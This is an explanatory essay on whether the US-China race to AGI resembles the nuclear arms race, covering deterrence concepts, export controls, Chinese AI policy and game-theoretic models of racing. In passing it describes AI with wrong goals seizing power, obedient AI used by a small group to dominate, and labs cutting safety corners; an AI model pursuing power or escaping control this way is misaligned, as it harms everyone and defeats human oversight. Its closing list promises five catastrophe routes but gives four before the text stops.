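# Racing to AGI and the Nuclear Arms Race: Does Competition Provoke War or Deter It?

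## What is the race to AGI, and why is it compared with the nuclear arms race?

The race to AGI is the competition among companies and states, chiefly in the United States and China, to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Observers disagree about whether the two governments are really racing, but politicians, executives and scholars often describe it as a race, and many of them see the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union as its closest precedent. That precedent supports opposite expectations about whether competition deters war or provokes it. The superpowers armed against each other for four decades without going to war with each other, but in that time they went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba and several near misses.

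### AGI, superintelligence and the value of a lead

AGI has no agreed definition. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, uses several, most of which describe a system that matches or beats people at a wide range of valuable tasks, with some autonomy. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable" tasks (quoted in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib, 2025). Forecasters now expect AGI sooner than they used to. Many people expect it within a decade and a few believe it already exists, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

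Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers on the race often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably, although the two imply different dangers. A state with AGI would have an enormous skilled workforce, but it might benefit only as AGI spread through its economy, and rivals could deploy their own AGI. For this reason, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, a critique of the case for racing, treat superintelligence as the clearest route to military dominance.

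The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI speeds up AI research, a process called an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that, because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed every person at intellectual work could design better machines still. In the *Situational Awareness* essay *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms were making AI training about three times as efficient each year. Once AI could do an AI researcher's job, he reckoned, a leading company might run the equivalent of 100 million researchers on its chips, and these might make a decade of such gains, a factor of about 100,000, in a year or less. He thought the main limit would be computing power, since researchers need chips to run experiments and the automated ones would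 have no more chips than the humans had. But he expected them to use those chips at least ten times as well, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Rendall and colleagues think the use of AI coding agents in AI engineering may already show the early stages of an intelligence explosion. They also report sceptics' objection that even a brilliant idea has to get through procurement and production before it changes anything.

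An intelligence explosion matters to rivals because it could turn a small lead into a large one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the example of a project that takes nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that drives most of its own progress, and three more months to reach superintelligence. If that project has a six-month lead, it reaches superintelligence three months before its rival's AI starts driving most of its own progress. The lead is still six months, but the gap in capability has become vast. Bostrom looked at six technologies the superpowers had competed over, from the fission bomb to the crewed spacecraft, and found that the leader was ahead by between about one month and five years. An ordinary lead would therefore be enough to create a large gap in capability if the explosion were fast, but would matter much less if it took decades.

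Bostrom called the prize a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a LessWrong essay, quotes his book as saying the lead must be "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Aschenbrenner, in the *Situational Awareness* essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31 tanks to Iraq's 3,000 or more. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, and Katzke and Futerman point out that to be decisive against a nuclear power, superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military capability and also undermine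 the other side's ability to retaliate.

Racing means speeding up development, or accepting more risk, because a rival might get there first. A company is racing if it cuts short its safety tests because a competitor is about to release a model, but not if it works quickly to please its customers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Bostrom took up the idea in his book, which argues, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28*, that all sides may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, objected in the same guide that the model was probably too simple, since customers might reward careful firms and safety might even help performance. By 2025 he was less hopeful, and wrote in his essay for Kreps and colleagues that fierce competition had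 already led companies to cut corners.

### The vocabulary of deterrence

Most of the other terms in the debate come from nuclear strategy. Deterrence means preventing an act by making its consequences look too severe or its success look unlikely. In deterrence by punishment, a state warns that it will answer an attack on its cities by destroying the attacker's. In deterrence by denial, it might bury its data centres so deeply that bombing them would achieve little. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, applies both ideas to attacks on AGI projects. He notes that deterrence by punishment is weaker when the victim of a cyberattack or an act of sabotage cannot tell who carried it out.

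To punish a nuclear attack, a country must also have weapons left to fire. A secure second strike is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. American missile submarines provide this ability because they are scattered and hidden under the oceans. When two rivals both have a secure second strike, they are in a state of mutual assured destruction, as the United States and the Soviet Union were in the later Cold War.

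Strategic stability means that no side gains by striking first, in a crisis or in calm times. Moving missiles from fixed silos to submarines, for example, can increase stability because an enemy then has less to gain from striking first. Katzke and Futerman take as their model a 1990 joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set out to remove "incentives for a first nuclear strike" by favouring weapons that could survive one.

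States can undermine this stability without meaning any harm. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe, so they respond with similar steps. For example, one country builds a missile shield to protect its people, and its neighbour, no longer sure that its own missiles would get through, builds more of them. The political scientist Robert Jervis traced the problem to uncertainty about what the other side has and what it intends. Sarah Kreps argues in her essay for the RAND collection that AI makes this uncertainty worse. States can count missile silos by satellite, but progress in AI is harder to observe because it sits in code, datasets and private computing clusters.

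Fear of a rival can lead to two kinds of attack. A preventive attack, whether by arms, cyber operation or sabotage, aims to stop a rival from growing stronger later. A strike on a half-finished AI data centre would be an example. A pre-emptive attack tries to forestall an attack that seems imminent, as when a state launches its missiles because it believes the enemy is about to launch. Writers on AI often confuse the two terms. Katzke and Futerman, for instance, call a strike on an unfinished superintelligence project "preemptive", although it would be preventive. The difference matters because a state considering a preventive attack usually has months or years to reconsider or bargain.

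### How the nuclear comparison arose

The comparison is older than the current AI boom. Shulman (2011) warned that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage and so start an arms race between states. Bostrom's book drew a parallel with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb and could, in principle, have used its monopoly to dominate the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a retelling of the relevant chapter, recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported a preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union, and that the mathematician John von Neumann also advocated one. The United States instead proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear weapons under an international agency, but the Soviet Union refused it. Bostrom thought fewer of the restraints that held the Americans back would apply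 to a superintelligent AI in the same position. He also expected governments to take an interest well before that point, and warned that a powerful state unable to acquire a foreign AI project might destroy it.

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would create a situation unseen since the start of the atomic era, and that the United States had to build it before China did. He likened AGI to the atomic bomb and superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which within seven years made a single weapon a thousand times as powerful. In a further essay, *The Project*, he predicted that the government would step in, much as it had with the wartime Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, once most leading scientists believed success was close.

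Five months later, in its *2024 Report to Congress*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China, placed this first among its ten key recommendations, and all 12 members voted for the report. It proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence procurement rating that would give the project national priority. Its definition of AGI included the ability to "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. The commission can only advise Congress, but the language of a race persisted, and by September 2026, as Rendall and colleagues record, President Trump was proclaiming that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

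### A standoff or an attack?

People who compare the AGI race to the nuclear arms race draw two conflicting lessons, partly because they have different periods of the Cold War in mind.

People who compare the AI race to the era of mutual assured destruction expect it to end in a stable standoff, in which each side can ruin the other's plans and neither dares to move. Goldstein and Salib consider nuclear deterrence central to keeping the superpowers out of total war. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would seek a similar balance by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Kreps also thinks racing could lead to stability, but for a different reason. She argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when states must guess at each other's progress, so a fast and fairly open race could be safer than a slow, secret one. Her argument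 depends on some openness between rivals, who have good reason to be secretive, and she concedes that a state may be worse off if it reveals its progress while another hides its own.

Comparing the AGI race to the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s, when there was talk of bombing the Soviet Union before it could catch up, gives more reason to fear that racing will provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Katzke and Futerman argue that this danger follows from the assumptions behind the case for racing, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If the United States can reason this way, so can China, which would then have to see an American project as a threat to its existence. A limited strike on data centres or chip factories might look less dangerous to China than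 waiting. The United States could escape this risk only if China failed to grasp the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China believed it could win the race itself. Anyone who wants to race because they believe superintelligence would be decisive should therefore expect a violent reaction, though the argument does not establish that this belief is correct.

Aschenbrenner partly agrees. He wants America to race, but he writes in *Situational Awareness* that at first "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". He also doesn't expect a balance like that of the late Cold War. Arms control was stable in the 1980s, he argues, because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated could gain little from a crash programme. In an AI race, cheating for a few months might be enough to gain everything. He hopes for an American lead of about two years, long enough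 to convince China that it has lost and should accept a deal. His case for racing therefore depends on a clear lead, but a rival that can see it is clearly losing has the strongest motive to attack before the race ends.

The strength of that motive depends largely on whether AGI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. If it could not, Goldstein and Salib argue, the winner of the race would not rule the world, and the loser could still defend its own territory. If AGI could defeat a deterrent, nuclear states would take extreme risks to keep their arsenals usable, whoever was ahead. Mueller adds, in the RAND collection, that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so even a mistaken fear of being disarmed could start a war. The question is whether competition to build AGI makes war between the United States and China more or less likely, and under what conditions.

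## Are the United States and China racing to AGI?

American companies are racing one another to AGI. The American government says it is in a race with China, but its officials disagree about whether the goal is AGI. China is also competing hard in AI, and several of its leading developers say they want to build AGI. But as of late 2026, there is no public sign that the Chinese state has started a crash programme to get there first. Most of the debate is about how reassuring that is.

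### What Washington has said and spent

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race", which called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). According to Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the plan's methods included cutting regulation, building data centres faster, discouraging states from passing their own AI laws and speeding up government purchases of AI, especially by the Department of Defense.

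The president and his cabinet have continued to talk this way. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 Trump insisted that America was ahead of China and everyone else, and would stay ahead. In clips from Brookings' recorded discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is "trailing substantially".

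Officials also disagree about what the race is for. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, thought America would win if 80 per cent of the world used its technology, which is a contest for market share that could go on for decades. By the autumn of 2026, however, the White House was calling the subject of its talks with China "superintelligence", as Liu and Widder (2026) point out in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*.

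Corporate spending looks more like a race to AGI than government policy does. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, planned to invest just over $53 billion in three years. Not all of the American money is meant for AGI, since these companies also rent out their data centres for ordinary business. The money is also private, whereas the "Manhattan Project" that the U.S.-China commission asked for in 2024 would be a government program.

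### Export controls

Washington has acted on the idea of an AGI race most clearly by trying to keep advanced chips out of China. The largest American data centres run hundreds of thousands of specialised AI chips, mostly designed by the American company Nvidia. A country that cannot buy or make such chips will struggle to train the best models. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to the chips and to the machines that make them.

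Fear of AGI was part of the reason. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo describes how the concern in Washington shifted during 2021 and 2022, from anyone misusing advanced AI to the possibility that China might reach AGI first and use it to gain "unspecified advantages". Transformer traces the policy to three ideas that became popular among Biden's officials, especially after ChatGPT came out: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would dominate permanently. If all three are true, keeping chips from a rival for even a year or two could decide the contest.

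The Trump administration has been less consistent. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl attributes the decision to a belief that selling "good enough" chips would earn money for American companies and spread American standards without endangering the country's lead. Sacks had argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. A government that expected a decisive contest within a few years would hardly have allowed these sales, so the decision is evidence that the White House was not then racing to AGI in Aschenbrenner's sense. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the American stance was hardening again and Anthropic,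 which makes the Claude models, was pressing for tighter controls.

The effectiveness of the controls is uncertain, partly because each side interprets the same evidence in its own favour. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to its American rivals with what seemed to be a small fraction of their computing power. DeepSeek had trained it on H800s, chips Nvidia had weakened so it could legally sell them to China. Liu and Widder compared official and popular reactions in the two countries. American officials saw the chips as a loophole and wanted to close it. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, presented R1 as proof that the blockade had failed and that sanctions only push Chinese firms to innovate. Engineers on the Chinese forum Zhihu were more sober, noting that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

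### What China is building

China's ambitions in AI began well before the chip controls. In 2017 its State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing a race date from then. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master high-end chips and basic software, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges".

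China's official plans, however, barely mention AGI. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of China's national strategy. The initiative aims to raise growth and cope with an ageing population by using AI across industries. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the wording is cautious and sets no target. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful tool more than a machine that overtakes humanity.

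Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke conclude in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They say most of the country's influential policy advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Two of China's best-known AI scientists, Zhu Songchun and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, argue that true AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. If Chinese leaders listen to them, they would have reason to invest in robots as well as larger language models. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that China already operates roughly two million industrial robots.

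CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society but disputes the inference that it has therefore played down AGI. A country can spread AI and pursue AGI at the same time. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, another leading developer, have all said they want to build AGI, though they have far less money than their American competitors. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Official documents are also weak evidence about intentions, because a government planning to race in secret would have no reason to announce it.

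China's best models are close behind America's. Chan put the gap at "several months or more" in April 2026, with American models clearly ahead in mathematics, coding and long tasks that models do on their own. Kahl thinks the difference is already marginal for everyday work such as drafting, translating and answering customers.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Kahl estimates that American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. An analysis that Anthropic cited in a May 2026 paper suggests the gap in chipmaking will widen. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Huawei, China's main hope for a home-grown alternative to Nvidia, will supply 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

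Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories stay close to American ones with far fewer resources by smuggling chips, renting American computing power through data centres abroad, and copying American models. They copy through distillation, which means training a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have used thousands of fake accounts to collect these answers. Tarun Chhabra, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, also told the Senate that distillation lets Chinese firms stay "right on our heels" (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic has a commercial interest in this explanation, and the efficiency of Chinese engineers must account for some of the closeness.

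If distillation matters a lot, the gap of several months could be misleading, because distillation relies on models that outsiders can query. A laboratory that used its newest models only internally, to speed up its research, would leave imitators much less to copy, and the gap could grow when it mattered most. But if stolen or smuggled technology can keep China within months of the frontier, an American lead may never be secure enough to be decisive.

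### Several races, few finish lines

Much of the confusion comes from the word "race". In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre separate the competition into five races. The first is the race to innovate, which they identify with the race to AGI. The second is between the two governments to get AI into their armed forces and intelligence agencies. The third is to use AI throughout the economy, and the fourth is to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and technical standards. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should want to avoid.

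They believe the United States is narrowly ahead in the first and in a weaker position in the others. American companies excel at software, but China installs more industrial robots than any other country and runs some factories around the clock without workers. Its system for adapting civilian technology for military use may also be faster than the Pentagon's procurement. In poorer countries, subsidised Chinese systems that are "good enough" may win customers American firms have neglected.

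The value of being first differs among these contests. In the race to AGI it could be worth almost everything, but only if AGI leads quickly to something much stronger and the leader can keep others from copying it. Kahl and Mitre doubt this because advanced models become widely available, and the advantage then goes to whoever uses them best. A country that brings AI into its factories two years late loses two years of extra output but can still catch up. Military adoption is more dangerous because even a temporary advantage might tempt a government to use it, though rivals can often copy or counter a new weapon. Selling AI technology to the world rewards an early start because customers find it costly to switch, but the leader gains influence and income rather than the power to disarm its rivals.

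In his 2026 article, Kahl predicts that neither country will win outright. He expects an "asymmetric" division, with America ahead in the most advanced AI services and China ahead in cheap models and in AI for machines and factories. This would be better for peace than a race with one winner, since a government losing market share can respond in many ways short of violence.

### A story that makes itself true

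Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further than Kahl and Mitre. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He says a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the stronger versions of this story come almost entirely from the West. He argues that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

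In 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors followed this with a paper, "When the Chips Are Down", on technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed race. One co-author sets out much of its evidence in the Transformer article. According to the *New Yorker*, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead, on a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In its suggestions to the government for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

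This is good evidence that companies profit from talk of a race. It does not show that the talk is false, since an arms manufacturer can profit from warning about a real enemy. The case that it is false depends on a reading of Chinese policy that also has support outside Ó hÉigeartaigh's circle. Chan thinks China is running several races of its own, mainly for efficiency and adoption, and the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, also deny that there is a real race.

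The more worrying claim is that belief in a race could start one. Liu and Widder describe how American officials cite a race to justify new spending and restrictions, then point to those measures as proof of the race. Beijing, seeing its access to chips cut off and reading that Washington wants "global dominance", might then pour money into AGI to avoid being left helpless, and Americans would take this as confirmation that they had been right all along. There are hints of this already. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one anecdote, and Xi's call to master chips could be a reaction to American pressure or an ambition China would have had anyway. So far, the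 Chinese government has not responded to four years of chip controls by racing to AGI.

### The case for urgency

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a different reason to worry about China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that AI companies slow down, because AI is increasingly building its own successors and safety work cannot keep up. But as Bauschard (2026) explains Amodei's argument in *The Race to What?*, American companies can give up only as much time as their lead over Chinese projects, or those projects will pull ahead. If the lead is eight months, for example, they can spend up to eight months on safety. Amodei therefore also asks Washington to stop the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China and to act against smuggling, since by his reasoning anything that lengthens the lead allows more time for caution.

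Amodei's concern about China does not depend on Beijing having decided to race. A Chinese company might build AGI for its own reasons, without any national programme, and the state could then take over the technology. Amodei expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to take the risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if those projects kept control of their AI, he writes, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He repeated the point in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and that America should talk to China about safety while keeping its export controls.

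Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of Amodei's argument vague. A country whose AI models score better on tests still has to mine the minerals, build the factories and train the engineers before it can produce drones, and Amodei does not say how large a lead would bring military domination, or in which abilities. Bauschard also asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese government immediately dismissed the plan in those terms, and an expert in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) called Amodei's language "groundless". Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competition, so the charge of self-interest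 has some merit, but it does not settle whether a lead in AI would bring military domination.

*Superpowers and AGI*, a report that Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security in August 2026, argues that AGI would not bring dominance automatically. It sets out five mechanisms by which Washington or Beijing might turn AGI into geopolitical influence, or lose influence as it arrives. The danger is therefore conditional, but Stokes does not think it is small. A former White House official, he has said that the United States should start preparing for scenarios in which it has to take extreme measures, including espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres, to stop China from achieving AGI. He wants the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to work out now what they would need to know to justify such steps.

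### What a Chinese crash programme would look like

If people are planning on that scale, it matters whether they could recognise a Chinese crash programme. The best sign would be Beijing gathering the country's scarce AI chips under central control. Chinese companies have too few chips to compete individually with the largest American projects, so a serious national attempt to build AGI by the American method of ever larger training runs would almost have to pool them. Transformer reports no concerted move to pool chips, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no investment on the scale of a Manhattan Project.

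Secrecy would be another sign that China was racing. Rendall and colleagues, who think China could still be provoked into racing, note that AI so far lacks the secrecy and technology controls that surround nuclear weapons. Chinese companies publish some of their best models for anyone to download, with their government's encouragement. A state that thought these models were about to decide the balance of power would probably stop companies from giving them away. It might also move leading researchers from companies and universities into closed laboratories. It might set a date for AGI in its internal plans, though foreigners would learn of the date only through espionage.

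Some possible signs of a Chinese sprint to AGI have already appeared, but they are hard to interpret. China has told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, and the Bank of China has announced a one trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) investment in AI. A government preparing a sprint might do both, but travel warnings are also a normal precaution against spying or arrest, and the investment would also fit a plan to spread AI through industry. Large new data centres would be just as ambiguous, because the same chips can train a frontier model or run millions of copies of an ordinary one. An end to open releases would be easier to see, but Chinese companies might also stop publishing their models just to charge for them.

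## Why do states and companies race when they see the danger?

Racing can be the sensible choice for each competitor even when all of them would be better off slowing down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every other competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from this exchange.

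Researchers have tried to explain the problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. In some of their models, competitors keep racing because any that left would be worse off, while in others self-interest favours restraint. The results differ mostly because researchers make different assumptions about how bad a disaster would be compared with losing, and about whether one competitor's caution makes anyone safer.

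### Trading safety for speed

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, builds the first AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

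A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Enmity here measures how bad a team thinks defeat is compared with disaster, so a team that came to fear disaster more would have a lower e, even if it didn't like its rivals any better.

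A team that cuts safety a little is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them, or complete safety if μ/(en) is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because skill then matters more to who wins and a team gains less by cutting corners.

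If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader sets its safety level to its lead divided by e. At that level, the second team gains nothing by cutting its own precautions to catch up. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

With μ set at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

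| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Surprisingly, a race is generally more dangerous when teams know more about their own and their rivals' strength. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. A team that knows neither its own strength nor its rivals' has less reason to gamble. There are exceptions, such as when skill matters little and enmity is low. It can then be safer for every team to know all the teams' strengths than for each to know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also admit that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement would need.

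This complicates Sarah Kreps's argument that a fairly open race would be safer than a secret one. Openness might calm governments that fear a surprise, but it might also show them that they are closely matched. Kreps is concerned with war and Armstrong and colleagues with accidents, and openness could reduce the risk of war while increasing the risk of accidents.

### A prisoner's dilemma between two countries

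*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), replaces the teams with two countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline path to AGI and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so receives a payoff of A, and the other receives a smaller payoff of B because it can still adopt the technology later. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which covers misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers, so the model already assumes that the countries weigh the risk of war.

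Suppose, for illustration, that A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.25 and c is 10. If both countries stay at baseline, each has an expected payoff of 60, the average of 100 and 20. If Country 1 accelerates alone, it has a three-in-four chance of 100 and a one-in-four chance of 20, for an expected payoff of 80, or 70 after subtracting c. Country 2's expected payoff is 40, or 30 after subtracting c. In the table, Country 1's payoff comes first.

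| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Whatever Country 2 does, Country 1 does better by accelerating. It gets 70 instead of 60 if Country 2 is careful, and 50 instead of 30 if Country 2 accelerates. The same is true of Country 2, so both accelerate and get 50, although they would have gotten 60 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after two suspects who each gain by betraying the other but would both be better off if neither did.

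The dilemma arises whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The left-hand side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival is careful, which is 20 in this example. If the cost rises from 10 to 30, accelerating against a careful rival earns 50, less than the 60 from staying careful, so neither country has a reason to accelerate if both are careful. But against a rival that is accelerating, accelerating still earns 30, while caution earns 10. The countries now face a coordination game, in which racing and restraint are both stable because each country does best by matching the other.

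In this model, no loss c is large enough to make it worth a country being careful alone, because one country's haste is enough to cause the whole loss. Once a rival is racing, the careful country suffers c anyway, so c no longer affects its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that competitors who fear coming second will race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is".

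Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racing countries created more danger than one. Suppose the harm is 30 when one country accelerates and 60 when both do. Country 1 would then do better by staying careful even if its rival raced, getting 10 instead of 0. This assumption seems at least as realistic as the original one, because two hurried projects create two chances of a serious failure.

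### What changes when the game repeats

Countries can also revise their choices as they go. When an ordinary prisoner's dilemma repeats a known number of times, nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. If the players don't know when the game will end and care enough about the future, they can keep cooperating by threatening to punish cheating. AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game, perhaps before any punishment takes effect.

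In the repeated version of the RAND model, AGI may arrive in any round. The two countries could adopt a grim trigger, in which both stay at baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Suppose the payoffs are those in the first table, with no income from AI before AGI. If the chance of AGI in a given round is 10 per cent, a country that cheats gets 70 if AGI arrives in that round and otherwise faces a race worth 50. That averages 52, less than the 60 from cooperating, so the threat of a race deters cheating. If the chance is 60 per cent, cheating averages 62 and the threat fails.

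Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer, even if nothing else changes. It is easier if careful development brings in more money in the meantime. It also depends on how quickly each side can catch the other cheating, because a "round" is the time a country needs to notice and respond. If a government could hide a crash programme for two years, the rounds would be much longer than if its rivals found out in a month.

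Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), gives less reason for optimism about repetition. It models the contest between the United States and China as a game in which each can sabotage the other. Cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, meaning that each country does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other does the same. Root then adds repeated play, "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI, and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes the competition more unstable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

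In Abraham and colleagues' model, countries hurt each other only by building AGI too hastily, while in Root's they sabotage each other's projects before AGI exists. Supporters of MAIM hope the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, but in Root's basic model sabotage is what happens when cooperation fails.

### When self-interest favours restraint

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's, so countries should rank racing alone below mutual restraint. Many advocates of racing, they think, rank the two the other way round. They reconstruct the usual view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does (only the order of the numbers matters). Swapping the 4 and the 3 turns the dilemma into a coordination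 game.

One reason is that the winner would share in the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which a race could end in catastrophe:

- AI with the wrong goals takes power.
- A small group uses obedient AI to dominate everyone else.
- A rival starts a preventive war.
- A series of disruptions breaks down society's ability to cope.
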